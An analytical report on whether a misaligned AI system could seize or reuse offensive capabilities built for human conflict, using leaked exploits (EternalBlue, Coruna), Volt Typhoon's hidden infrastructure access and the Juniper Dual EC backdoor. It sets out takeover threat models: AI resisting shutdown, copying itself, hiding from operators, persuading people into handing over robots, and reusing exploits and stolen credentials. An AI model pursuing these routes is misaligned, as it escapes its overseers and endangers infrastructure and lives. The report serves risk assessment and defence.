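# Offensive AI capabilities built for conflict, and whether a misaligned AI system could use them

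## The worry, its premises and the four questions

States, armed forces, intelligence agencies and criminal groups build means of attacking one another. They write software that breaks into computers, keep hidden access to foreign networks, run systems that generate propaganda and put weapons on machines that steer themselves. Some biodefence laboratories also hold the pathogens they defend against. An offensive capability is any tool, trained AI model, form of access or physical asset that people make to harm or deceive an adversary or break into its systems. People build these capabilities for use against human opponents, but a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and operators did not intend, might also use them. Some writers on AI safety worry that such a system could take over or reuse these capabilities and so cause a catastrophe sooner, or more surely,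 than it could alone.

Several catalogues of AI risk contain a version of this idea. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper on testing AI models for dangerous abilities, lists "weapons acquisition" among them, which covers both gaining access to existing weapons and helping to build new ones. *Dark Speculation* (2025) gives the unauthorised control of advanced weapons, including nuclear arsenals, as one of four examples of catastrophic AI risk. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that AI systems could misuse lethal autonomous weapons with no human involved. These brief entries leave open who built the weapon, why it still worked and how the AI system gained access to it.

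*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a common distinction, separating accidents and misuse by people from AI systems that adopt goals against human interests. The worry here involves both, because people would build the offensive capabilities for their own conflicts and a misaligned system could later use them.

### Terms

An AI system can be misaligned without being conscious or hating anyone. A system trained to keep a service running might treat an operator's attempt to switch it off as an obstacle. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that resources, continued operation and freedom of action can help a system achieve many different goals, so it may seek them without valuing them for themselves. Whether a system does so depends on how its developers built it and what constrains it.

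A stockpile is a set of offensive capabilities that someone keeps for later use. It can hold tools, training and access. Tools include attack software and physical weapons. Anyone who obtains the software can copy it at almost no cost, whereas a missile is expensive to copy. Training means AI models that are skilled at attack, together with the data used to train them. Anyone who copies the file of numbers that makes up a model also copies its skill. Access means stolen passwords or hidden programs inside someone else's network. It works only on that network, and only until the owner discovers it.

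Much of the stockpile is software, so this report uses a few terms from computer security. An exploit is code or a method that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner did not permit. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, or an exploit for such a flaw. A patch is the maker's fix for a flaw, and it protects only the machines whose owners install it.

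An agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools and a memory and divides up the work. Safeguards are measures that limit what a model will do: training it to refuse some requests, screening its inputs and outputs with a separate model (a classifier), setting terms of use, and monitoring what users do with it.

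### The argument in five premises

1. Conflict leads states and other attackers to build offensive capabilities.
2. Some of these capabilities persist until a misaligned system able to exploit them exists.
3. That system can reach them.
4. It can use them.
5. They let it do harm that it could not otherwise do as soon or as surely.

If all five hold, human conflict adds to the danger from misaligned AI, over and above the damage people do to each other.

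The argument depends on the assumption that a dangerous misaligned system will exist. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes this as AI systems becoming highly capable, pursuing goals consistently over long periods, developing goals that conflict with human ones and seeking power to achieve them. A reader who rejects those claims can reject the argument without considering stockpiles. Chin describes a catastrophe as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and the five premises use the term in that sense. Human extinction is a far stronger claim, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that it needs its own account of why survival and recovery would fail.

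Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that evidence for one step of a pathway does not support the pathway as a whole. If each of the five premises here has a probability of 0.8, given that the ones before it hold, the probability of all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33, so the whole pathway can be improbable even when each step is plausible.

But the existence of many capabilities raises the overall probability, because only one has to satisfy every premise. Suppose the chance for any single capability is 5%. With twenty independent capabilities, the chance that at least one qualifies is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The true figure would be lower because real capabilities are not independent: a system too weak to use one exploit is probably too weak to use the next. All these numbers are invented for illustration, but they show how two careful people can consider the same premises and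 reach very different levels of concern.

People can object to different steps in the argument. Someone who doubts the premise about conflict can accept that states build weapons but argue that AI models would gain offensive capabilities anyway. AI developers train models to write and repair code for commercial reasons, and a model that can find a bug in order to fix it has some of the skills needed to exploit it.

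Software changes, which counts against the premise about persistence. Makers issue patches, administrators change passwords and organisations retire old machines, so an unused stockpile of exploits loses value over time.

Secrecy and separation count against the premise about reach. Intelligence agencies keep their best tools on air-gapped networks, which have no internet connection. An air gap protects less well against an attacker that needs no outside instructions, although something still has to carry that attacker onto the network. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that attack agents able to work without a link to their controllers could be more useful against classified and air-gapped networks.

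The premise that a misaligned system could use these capabilities looks stronger for software than for physical weapons. Chin says that AI agents could in theory carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, but in the biological pathway Chin describes, a malicious person produces and releases the pathogen. A misaligned system with a stolen weapon design would still need people or robots to build and use the weapon.

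Against the last premise stands a simple suspicion: a system clever enough to rob an intelligence agency might have little need of the loot.

### Three routes to a misaligned system

A capability can pass from its builders to a misaligned system in three ways, and different precautions block each of them.

A misaligned AI system may steal an offensive capability or find one. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from the existing literature, includes the possibility that AI systems hack into control systems and military hardware and commandeer weapons. To do this, a system would have to get past defenders who expect such attempts. Finding a capability is easier, because some attack tools end up on the open internet, where any system with a browser can download them.

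The builders may instead have put the capability into the system itself. They train a model to attack, connect it to a harness full of attack tools and give it authority to act, and the model turns out to have goals they did not intend. It then takes almost no further argument to show that the model could reach the capability and use it. The remaining questions are whether the builders notice in time and whether they can still stop it. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that rivalry pushes states towards autonomous cyber agents that could escape control.

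Organisations may delegate decisions to AI agents for reasons unrelated to reliability. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, they may do so because agents act faster, because agents that decide for themselves need less contact with headquarters, or because there are too many agents for people to supervise. The paper predicts more mistakes in these cases, namely accidental escalation and collateral damage, and adds that attacking organisations may tolerate more risk. Hitting the wrong target does not by itself make an agent misaligned, but the same loose supervision would make misalignment harder to spot.

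The remaining route is for a system to persuade or deceive the people who hold a capability into handing it over. *The AI risk repository* lists manipulation that gains an AI system access to resources or weapons. *AI 2027*, a published scenario of how advanced AI might develop, describes how this could happen. In one of its endings, the United States uses a superintelligent AI to industrialise quickly and manufactures robots for it to work with. The AI uses persuasion to smooth the rollout, which is easy because people already want the robots. Once it has enough of them, it releases a bioweapon. Tighter security would not have prevented this, because people gave the AI the robots willingly. The scenario illustrates a mechanism but is not evidence of how often persuasion would work.

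### The opposing argument

Conflict also leads to spending on defence. A state that fears foreign hackers looks for flaws in its own software, watches its networks for intruders and separates its important systems from the rest. Companies that criminals have robbed do the same. Attacks can also help defenders, since investigators may recover the exploit and the software's maker can then write a patch. Much of this work, usually called hardening, protects against any attacker, whether a foreign spy, a criminal or a misaligned system. On this view, the repairs matter more than the stockpile, and a misaligned system that appears after decades of human attack faces better-defended computer systems than one that appears after decades of peace.

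The argument is strongest where attackers use their capabilities and defenders learn from the attacks. It is weaker for a zero-day that an agency finds and keeps secret, because nobody repairs the flaw and the conflict has produced a weapon without a matching defence.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a forward-looking version of this objection to *AI 2027* in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He concedes that some of his proposed countermeasures look unrealistic on a short timetable in the present world. But the scenario assumes that technology will give humanity powers far beyond today's within about four years, and he asks what happens if both sides gain them. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in the scenario the defensive technology would itself come from AI, and that the best AI systems are allied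 with one another. They could fail to produce a crucial defence, or produce a poor one. The disagreement depends on who controls the defending systems. Buterin's argument is much stronger if there are many independent AI systems, some of them trustworthy, than if there is a single misaligned coalition.

Defensive and offensive capabilities are also hard to separate. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need agents with offensive skills. Each such agent helps with repair, but it is also one more thing worth stealing. Defensive agents may also have authority to stop programs, disconnect systems or wipe machines, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* warns that an attacker who can manipulate these agents may get them to cause the disruption.

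Sienicki and Sienicki offer a compact way to write down what is in dispute. They define a capability–control gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. Conflict plausibly raises both terms. Stolen exploits add to what a misaligned system can do, while intrusion detection and separate networks add to what can constrain it. The worry and its opposite disagree about which term rises more. The formula cannot settle the matter, because neither quantity has an agreed measure, and as Sienicki and Sienicki note, a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin while a constant one may already be unsafe.

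### What experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert survey that gives indirect evidence of how seriously specialists take the danger. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 AI risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds, see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points of probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

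"AI possessing dangerous capabilities" had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with competition between developers or states and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) if governments and companies carry on as they are, and at 12% with pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures.

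The category behind these numbers is broader than the worry about stockpiles. It covers AI systems that develop dangerous capabilities, gain access to them or receive them from others, and it counts harm from malicious people and malfunction as well as from misalignment. A separate category, for AI that pursues its own goals against human ones, stood at 9% with countermeasures. Because the categories overlap, multiplying or subtracting the figures cannot isolate the case of a misaligned system using human weapons.

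The size of the estimates is also uncertain. Saeri and colleagues describe them as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030, but for a much more extreme event, with a threshold of 800 million deaths.

### The four questions

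General estimates cannot decide the matter, so the useful evidence is about particular capabilities. We can test each one with four questions, which correspond to the last four premises: does the capability last, can a misaligned system reach it, can the system use it, and does it save the system work that it could not easily do itself?

A spare key under a flowerpot shows how the four questions differ. The key works until the householder changes the lock. To get it, a burglar has to reach the porch and guess the right pot. Even with the key, the burglar may need a code to turn off an alarm. How much the key helps also depends on the burglar's skill. It gives someone who can't pick a lock a way into the house, but it saves a skilled locksmith only a minute or two and perhaps allows a quieter entry.

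The last question is therefore always a comparison, and its answer can change as AI systems improve, as can the answers about reach and use. Only the question of whether a capability lasts depends mainly on what its human owners and targets do, and the answer differs between parts of a stockpile. A trained model keeps its skill as long as anyone keeps a copy, although its knowledge of current software becomes outdated. Hidden access to a network may last for years and then end abruptly when an administrator notices it. An exploit still works after the software's maker issues a patch, but only on machines whose owners have not installed it.

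## EternalBlue and Coruna, two state hacking tools that leaked

Governments have lost control of exploits before. EternalBlue was a US National Security Agency (NSA) exploit for Windows that a group of unknown people published in 2017. Coruna is a kit for breaking into iPhones, probably of American origin. In 2025, researchers found spies using it, and then thieves.

### EternalBlue and the worms of 2017

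The NSA, the US agency that gathers foreign intelligence from communications and computer networks, built EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in the Windows service that shares files and printers between machines. Nakashima and Timberg (2017) reported in the Washington Post article *NSA officials worried about the day its potent hacking tool would get loose* that the agency used the exploit for more than five years. Former officials told them that staff had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. The agency kept the flaw secret, which US rules on disclosing flaws allowed.

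In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools and offering others for sale. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools. Once the NSA knew of the theft, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online for free on 14 April. On 12 May a program called WannaCry began encrypting files and demanding ransom on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea for it. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It also displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no working way to recover their files. Criminals also used the exploit later that year in a banking trojan called Retefe, according to iVerify (2026), a company that sells phone security software.

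EternalBlue could break into a computer without anyone making a mistake, such as opening an attachment or typing a password into a fake page, which most break-ins require. The file-sharing service accepts messages from other machines, and a malformed message could make a vulnerable computer run the sender's code with full control. WannaCry looked for other computers that would answer, sent each one the exploit and installed a copy of itself, and every copy then did the same. Software that spreads this way, without human action, is called a worm. If each infected machine infected one more every hour (an invented rate), a single infection would become more than 65,000 in sixteen hours.

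WannaCry slowed on its first day, partly by luck. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web address that the program tried to contact before it did anything else. Once the address was active, new copies shut down.

Many computer owners had still not installed Microsoft's patch when WannaCry appeared, 59 days after its release, or when NotPetya appeared, 105 days after. Patching can be slow because hospitals run scanners and other equipment on old versions of Windows, large firms test updates before installing them, and most big networks contain machines that nobody keeps track of. *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (UK National Audit Office, 2017) found that the attack disrupted at least 34% of health service trusts in England, and that the infected organisations had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. Microsoft no longer supported Windows XP,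 and offered a free patch for it to everyone only after the outbreak had begun.

NotPetya could also infect patched computers. It entered companies through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by many Ukrainian businesses. Inside a network, it attacked unpatched machines with EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit. It also copied passwords from the memory of each computer it infected and used them to log in to others. One unpatched machine could therefore expose a whole network, because the patch didn't stop NotPetya from logging in with a stolen administrator's password.

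The damage estimates are much less certain than the dates. The usual estimate for WannaCry, $4 billion, comes from Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers. Cyence published it within days of the attack, before most victims had counted their costs. The usual estimate for NotPetya is $10 billion. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) took that figure from a White House assessment, which former official Tom Bossert confirmed to Greenberg. The article also lists the losses of six large companies, including $870 million for the drug maker Merck and $300 million for the shipping line Maersk. Those six losses add up to about $2.3 billion, so more than three quarters of the total depends on an assessment whose calculations the government has not published.

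Neither figure measures the damage due to EternalBlue alone. WannaCry could hardly have spread without it, but NotPetya also spread using stolen passwords and would have done serious harm without EternalBlue. Even $10 billion is only a tenth of the $100 billion in losses that counted as catastrophic in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues.

### Coruna, from spies to thieves

Taking over an iPhone from a web page requires several exploits used in sequence, called a chain. One runs code in the browser, others get that code out of the restricted environment where the browser runs, and another takes control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), the kit of that name holds 23 exploits that form five full chains. They cover iPhones running iOS 13.0 (September 2019) through iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023).

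Google's researchers saw three groups use Coruna in succession. In February 2025, they captured parts of an exploit chain that a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using in highly targeted operations. That summer, they found the same software on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of industrial equipment sellers and local services. A suspected Russian espionage group was using the sites to deliver it only to selected iPhone users in a particular area. At the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China used it on a large set of fake Chinese financial websites to attack any vulnerable iPhone that visited, regardless of location.

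The criminals had also changed what the kit did after the break-in. Their added program searched photographs for QR codes and notes for phrases such as "bank account", and it stole from cryptocurrency apps. Google's researchers say surveillance vendors' software does not usually do this. They also noticed comments in the program's log messages that a language model might have written.

Like EternalBlue, Coruna did much of its known harm after a patch was available. The browser flaw that Google caught in February 2025 had been fixed by Apple in January 2024. According to Google's list of the exploits, one exploit against the iPhone's memory protections worked up to iOS 17.4, but the kit's newest browser exploit worked only up to 17.2.1, so a phone running iOS 17.3 was safe from the full chain. The memory-protection exploit could become useful again if someone paired it with a new browser flaw.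 Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that several groups now have advanced techniques that they can reuse and adapt to newly found flaws.

Coruna remained in use after its public exposure in March 2026. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes a criminal operation that bought online advertisements to lure iPhone users to pages carrying Coruna and three other kits. Between May and November 2026, Roshan and Stein linked more than 480 advertising domains to the operation, which had targets in over 47 countries. Code found on an exposed server checks a visitor's iOS version and selects a matching kit. The operation used Coruna against older phones, almost three years after Apple released the last iOS version the kit can attack. AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) cites a security report in which criminal attacks account for most detections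 of iPhone spyware.

### Who built Coruna, and how it got out

Google's researchers established who used the kit, but they say it is "unclear" how it passed between those users, and they suggest a market in second-hand exploits. They do not say who built it, though they note that the code contains extensive documentation in native English.

iVerify, which analysed the kit independently, goes further, with varying confidence. Its press release speaks of "some evidence" for a leaked US government tool. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) says that a state almost certainly built the kit, "very likely the United States". Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the company, told a webinar on the same day that American origin was "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", as Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reported.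 The company earns its living from phone security, so it gains from an alarming story, but its argument from the style and quality of the code is one that other specialists can check.

Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security firm, compared Coruna's code with that of Operation Triangulation, an espionage campaign it had discovered in 2023 on the iPhones of dozens of its own employees. Russian officials blamed that campaign on the NSA. Kaspersky concluded that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both. One of Coruna's five kernel exploits is an updated version of one from Triangulation, and the other four use the same underlying framework. Two of those four date from after the campaign became public. The code also checks for the test version of iOS in which Apple fixed the flaws Kaspersky had reported. This evidence ties Coruna to Triangulation but does not identify who ran Triangulation.

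Two former employees of L3Harris, an American defence contractor, told TechCrunch that its hacking division, Trenchant, had developed Coruna at least in part, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Both had known the company's iPhone tools. They spoke anonymously because they had no permission to discuss their work, and outsiders cannot check their account.

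The court record covers a narrower matter, the theft and sale of eight "cyber-exploit components." Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, according to Lawfare. He admitted stealing the components from his employer over three years and selling them to a Russian broker that publicly advertises to customers including the Russian government. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* recounts that he signed written contracts with the broker, sent the material by encrypted means and took payment in cryptocurrency, some of it for continuing support. He admitted that his employer lost $35 million.

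Williams's sales may plausibly explain how Coruna reached Russia, but this is an inference. The former employees say that Trenchant wrote some of Coruna. Williams, Trenchant's manager, sold exploits to a Russian broker from 2022 onwards, and a suspected Russian group was using Coruna by 2025. But the Department of Justice names neither Coruna nor L3Harris in its account of the case, and Lawfare points out that the department has not specified which exploits Williams sold. We also can't tell from the number of components, eight, whether they match Coruna, because they could be parts of one chain or contain several exploits each. Nor would a sale to Russia explain how the first known user, the surveillance company's customer, got the kit, unless the broker or someone else sold it more than once.

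The doubt about Williams's link to Coruna matters less for the question of misaligned AI than it would in a criminal trial, because his conviction shows that one trusted person sold a foreign broker exploits meant for the US government and its allies.

### Rivals who copied tools without a leak

A state can also lose control of an exploit by using it. The attack sends code to the victim's machine, and a victim who records the traffic may be able to reconstruct the exploit.

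In *Buckeye* (2019), the American security company Symantec reported that an espionage group was using a variant of an NSA hacking tool more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. Symantec calls the group Buckeye, and the US government has linked it to China. From March 2016, the group used its own exploit tool to deliver a variant of DoublePulsar, an NSA program that keeps hidden access to a machine after an exploit has broken in. Because the variant differed from the leaked NSA version, Symantec thought the group had rebuilt the tools from traffic it captured during an NSA attack. Symantec could not rule out theft from a poorly protected NSA server or a leak by an insider.

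*The Story of Jian* (2021), by the Israeli security firm Check Point, describes a second case. Jian is an exploit that gives an attacker who is already on a Windows machine full control of it. Microsoft had first attributed it to the Chinese group APT31. Check Point compared it with the files in the Shadow Brokers' release and concluded that APT31 had copied an NSA exploit in 2014 and used the copy from at least 2015. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, so the group had about two years' use of the American exploit before it leaked.

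Both findings rely on similarities in code and the dates of samples, which are good evidence of copying but weaker evidence of how it happened. They still cast doubt on the idea that a state's exploits are safe as long as it stores them securely. An AI system that monitors a network for intruders sees the same traffic as human analysts, so a misaligned one might acquire a state's exploits through its ordinary work, without breaking into an intelligence agency.

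### How fast a stock of exploits ages

Leaks and copying spread exploits, which stop working once the flaws they rely on are repaired. The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) measured how long zero-days stay secret, using a private group of exploit developers' collection of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. A zero-day stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after its discovery. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. In a given stock of zero-days, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws within a year.

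A simple model turns a mean lifetime into a forecast. Suppose that every exploit in the stock faces the same constant risk of discovery, however old it is. The share that survives for t years is then

S(t) = e^(−t/L),

where L is the mean lifetime. With L = 6.9 years the model predicts that a quarter of the stock will be gone after 2.0 years and that a quarter will outlast 9.6 years. That is close to what RAND found, although real exploits fail somewhat faster at the start.

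If exploits were lost at the rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, they would last about 17 years on average. That is longer than the mean life RAND found, so a constant rate cannot reproduce both of its results. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated that two or more people independently discover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. It used over 4,300 flaws that were already public, whereas RAND used one supplier's secret collection, and either sample may not represent an intelligence agency's stock. The table applies RAND's two figures to a stock of 100 exploits and adds a case in which AI-aided discovery cuts the mean life to one year.

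| Assumption | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% lost each year | 94 | 84 | 56 |
| Mean life of 6.9 years | 87 | 65 | 23 |
| Mean life of 1 year | 37 | 5 | 0 |

If secret flaws last as long on average as RAND estimated, a misaligned system that appears ten years from now would find about 23 of today's 100 still secret. If AI tools help software makers find flaws so quickly that the average falls to one year, none would be left.

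But agencies replace the exploits they lose. If an agency adds n exploits a year, each with mean life L, its stock settles at n × L. To keep 100 exploits, it needs about 14 or 15 new ones a year if they last 6.9 years, and 100 if they last only one. Whether faster discovery shrinks the stock therefore depends on how much it also helps the agency. RAND put the median time to turn a known flaw into a working exploit at 22 days, and AI tools could shorten that. A well-funded agency might keep its stock at the old size, but with newer exploits.

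The model also covers only the period before a flaw becomes public, but WannaCry and the criminals behind the Coruna advertisements did their damage afterward, on unpatched machines. An AI system that downloaded its tools from the open internet would also depend on unpatched machines.

### The four questions for a leaked exploit

A maintained kit can stay useful for longer than a single exploit. EternalBlue depends on one flaw, and the number of machines that still have it can only fall, unless someone reinstalls old systems. Coruna's builders replaced exploits as Apple patched the flaws they used, and kept going after Kaspersky exposed their earlier campaign. A thief who copies the kit gets only the version that existed that day, which is presumably why Williams's broker paid for support. A misaligned system with a stolen copy would have to maintain it itself.

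Defenders also gained from these episodes. The theft of EternalBlue led the NSA to report a flaw it had kept for years, and Triangulation led Apple to fix four zero-days. Coruna also checks whether a phone is in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that disables the features attackers most often abuse, and stops if it detects it. A reader of Schneier on Security asked whether the attack would succeed if someone removed that check. The check shows that the builders preferred to avoid such phones, perhaps because they feared detection, but it does not prove that the exploits would fail on them.

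Earlier human actions help an AI system most by making these tools easier to obtain. The Shadow Brokers' release made EternalBlue available to any AI agent with a browser, and mass use had a similar effect on Coruna. Google Threat Intelligence Group recovered the complete kit only when criminals began serving it to everyone, and Help Net Security's *Coruna* (2026) notes that a careless deployment of the debugging version revealed the exploits' internal names. iVerify claims that about half a dozen iPhone toolkits are circulating on the second-hand market at any time, but does not explain how it got that number.

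Williams's private sale is less applicable to a misaligned AI system, which would need either the kind of trusted access his employer gave him or a human accomplice. Buying from a broker looks easier. Encrypted transfers and cryptocurrency would not by themselves reveal that the buyer was an AI, but the system would need money, and a broker that sells to governments may want to know who its buyers are.

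The two cases provide the least evidence about whether an AI system could use a leaked tool, because every known recipient was human. The spies and criminals had their own servers, web domains, advertising accounts and ways to launder what they stole. An AI agent would have to acquire these without its operators noticing. The technical work is a smaller obstacle. Coruna has English documentation and interchangeable modules, which help a language model as much as a human programmer. A model may have written some of the criminals' log messages, but it would have played only a small part in adapting the kit, under human direction. Nobody has reported a model running Coruna on its own. EternalBlue requires even less skill, since WannaCry, an ordinary program with no intelligence, used it to spread around the world in a day.

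A worm's success also depends on its creator's goal. WannaCry's creators wanted ransom, so any vulnerable computer would do. A misaligned system trying to avoid shutdown or copy itself to other hardware would need particular machines, such as servers with powerful AI chips or the systems its developers use to monitor it. The owners of those machines are more likely to install patches promptly than a hospital or a family with an old iPhone. Old exploits would give the system many poorly secured machines, which it could use to hide its traffic, steal passwords or cause disruption, but they would help little against the targets it needed most. A new zero-day from a state's current stock would be far more useful, though agencies guard those exploits most closely.

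A leaked tool can save its new users a lot of work. Cole told Wired, as quoted by Schneier on Security, that Coruna "took millions of dollars to develop", and the Chinese thieves who used it probably could not have built it themselves. An AI system that can follow documentation but cannot find new flaws in an iPhone would benefit in the same way. A system that can find such flaws quickly would save some time and computing power, but might prefer its own exploits because defenders already know how to recognise the leaked ones.

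## Volt Typhoon and the reuse of hidden access to infrastructure

A state that wants to be able to cut off an enemy's electricity during a crisis breaks in early and keeps its access hidden, because it can't count on getting in at short notice. Security specialists call this pre-positioned access. The best-documented example is the work of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States and its allies attribute to the Chinese state.

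The main public account of Volt Typhoon is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in February 2024 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The US agencies confirmed that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the US mainland and in territories including Guam. In some networks, they found signs that the group had kept its access for at least five years. They gave no average, and the group may have had access to other networks for much less time.

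The US agencies have "high confidence" that the group is preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war. They say its choice of victims and its behaviour do not fit ordinary espionage. After stealing passwords, the group did little except study the network, and it returned over several years to steal new ones. It also looked for ways into operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches. The Record's *CISA, FBI warn of China-linked hackers pre-positioning* reports that the intruders moved around one water utility's network for nine months and reached a server with information on treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. In another case they got into a control system and could have entered a second.

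Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, a company that sells protection against attacks on industrial systems, reached the same conclusion about a group he considers "highly correlated" with Volt Typhoon. He says in a press report reposted on SoylentNews that the group was still entering American utilities in 2025 and that what it took was useful only for disruption or destruction.

All of this is an inference about intent, since the agencies describe no case in which the group switched anything off. China denies responsibility. In April 2024 Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang with no state sponsor. The Wall Street Journal reported a year later that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva and linked them to American support for Taiwan. The Journal relied on people familiar with the meeting, and the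 remarks were ambiguous.

### Living off the land

Volt Typhoon is hard to find because it mostly uses software its victims already have, a technique known as "living off the land". CISA's *People's Republic of China Cyber Threat* gives PowerShell, a command tool built into Windows, as an example.

The group usually enters through an internet-facing device, such as a router or firewall. It often uses public exploit code for a known flaw and sometimes a zero-day. It then obtains an administrator's password and logs in to the domain controller, the server that checks passwords for a whole Windows network. It copies the server's account database, which holds every password in scrambled form, and probably cracks the passwords on its own computers. From then on it can log in as a member of staff.

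Antivirus software that looks for known malicious files finds few or none, and the intruders' commands resemble an administrator's. CISA adds that the intruders deleted selected log entries and may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours. They also use some tools of their own. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) describes KeyDrift, custom malware that Cisco researchers found being used by a group whose infrastructure overlaps considerably with Volt Typhoon's.

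Anyone who stole Volt Typhoon's files would therefore find little special software. The valuable files would be a list of networks, their passwords and stolen diagrams of what is inside them. An AI system could copy these in seconds, but they would immediately start to go out of date. In one network, the group probably copied the account database from three domain controllers over four years, presumably because people had changed their passwords.

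### Covert networks of hijacked devices

Volt Typhoon also hides where it connects from. In April 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from nine other countries published *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices*. It describes how hackers relay their traffic through networks of hijacked home routers, cameras and other devices so that it leaves from a device near the target. The connection then looks to the victim like someone's home broadband.

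Hacking groups already share these networks. The British centre believes that most China-linked hackers use them and that several groups may use the same one. It cites evidence that Chinese security companies build and maintain them. One such company ran Raptor Train, which infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024. *KV-botnet*, by the American telecommunications company Lumen, found that a network of routers used by Volt Typhoon served several Chinese state groups.

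In December 2023 the FBI disrupted that network, the KV botnet. Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024) cites a security company's finding that the group quickly set up new servers, although nobody saw traffic on them until September 2024. Volt Typhoon had also begun building a different kind of network, which Lumen's researchers disclosed in October 2026 under the name Silent Train. Its operators hijack a chain of up to six devices, use it for one session and then restore the devices to their original state. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) reports that they could build a new chain in under two minutes and that sessions averaged about four hours. Lumen's monitoring led to hundreds of warnings to victims over three years and exposed at least four zero-days.

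Using temporary chains of routers makes the group harder to evict and its access harder to steal. Someone who took over one of the routers would control it only until the session ended.

### Access made by one party and used by another

Hackers sometimes deliberately hand over access to other groups. Dragos describes one group that breaks into networks and passes the access to a group that Dragos links to Volt Typhoon. *China-Linked APT Exploits Sitecore Zero-Day in Attacks on American Critical Infrastructure* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports on another group, probably Chinese, whose main task seems to be getting into valuable organisations. Access can apparently remain usable after the group that gained it is no longer involved. A misaligned AI system would usually have to take access from a group unwilling to share it, and there are precedents for that too.

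The most technical case involves Juniper, an American maker of network equipment. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of some of its firewalls. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016) worked out what part of that code did by comparing versions of the software.

From 2008 ScreenOS used a random number generator called Dual EC to help produce the keys for encrypted connections. Dual EC relies on two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points one can add together and multiply by whole numbers. The generator keeps a secret number s. It outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ, then takes the x-coordinate of sP as its next secret number. Working out s from sQ is not feasible. But suppose that someone knows a number d for which P = dQ.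 That person can guess the few missing bits of the output, recover the point sQ and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

This gives the generator's next secret number, and therefore all later outputs and the encryption keys made from them. Whoever chooses Q can arrange to know d, and so may be able to work out those keys.

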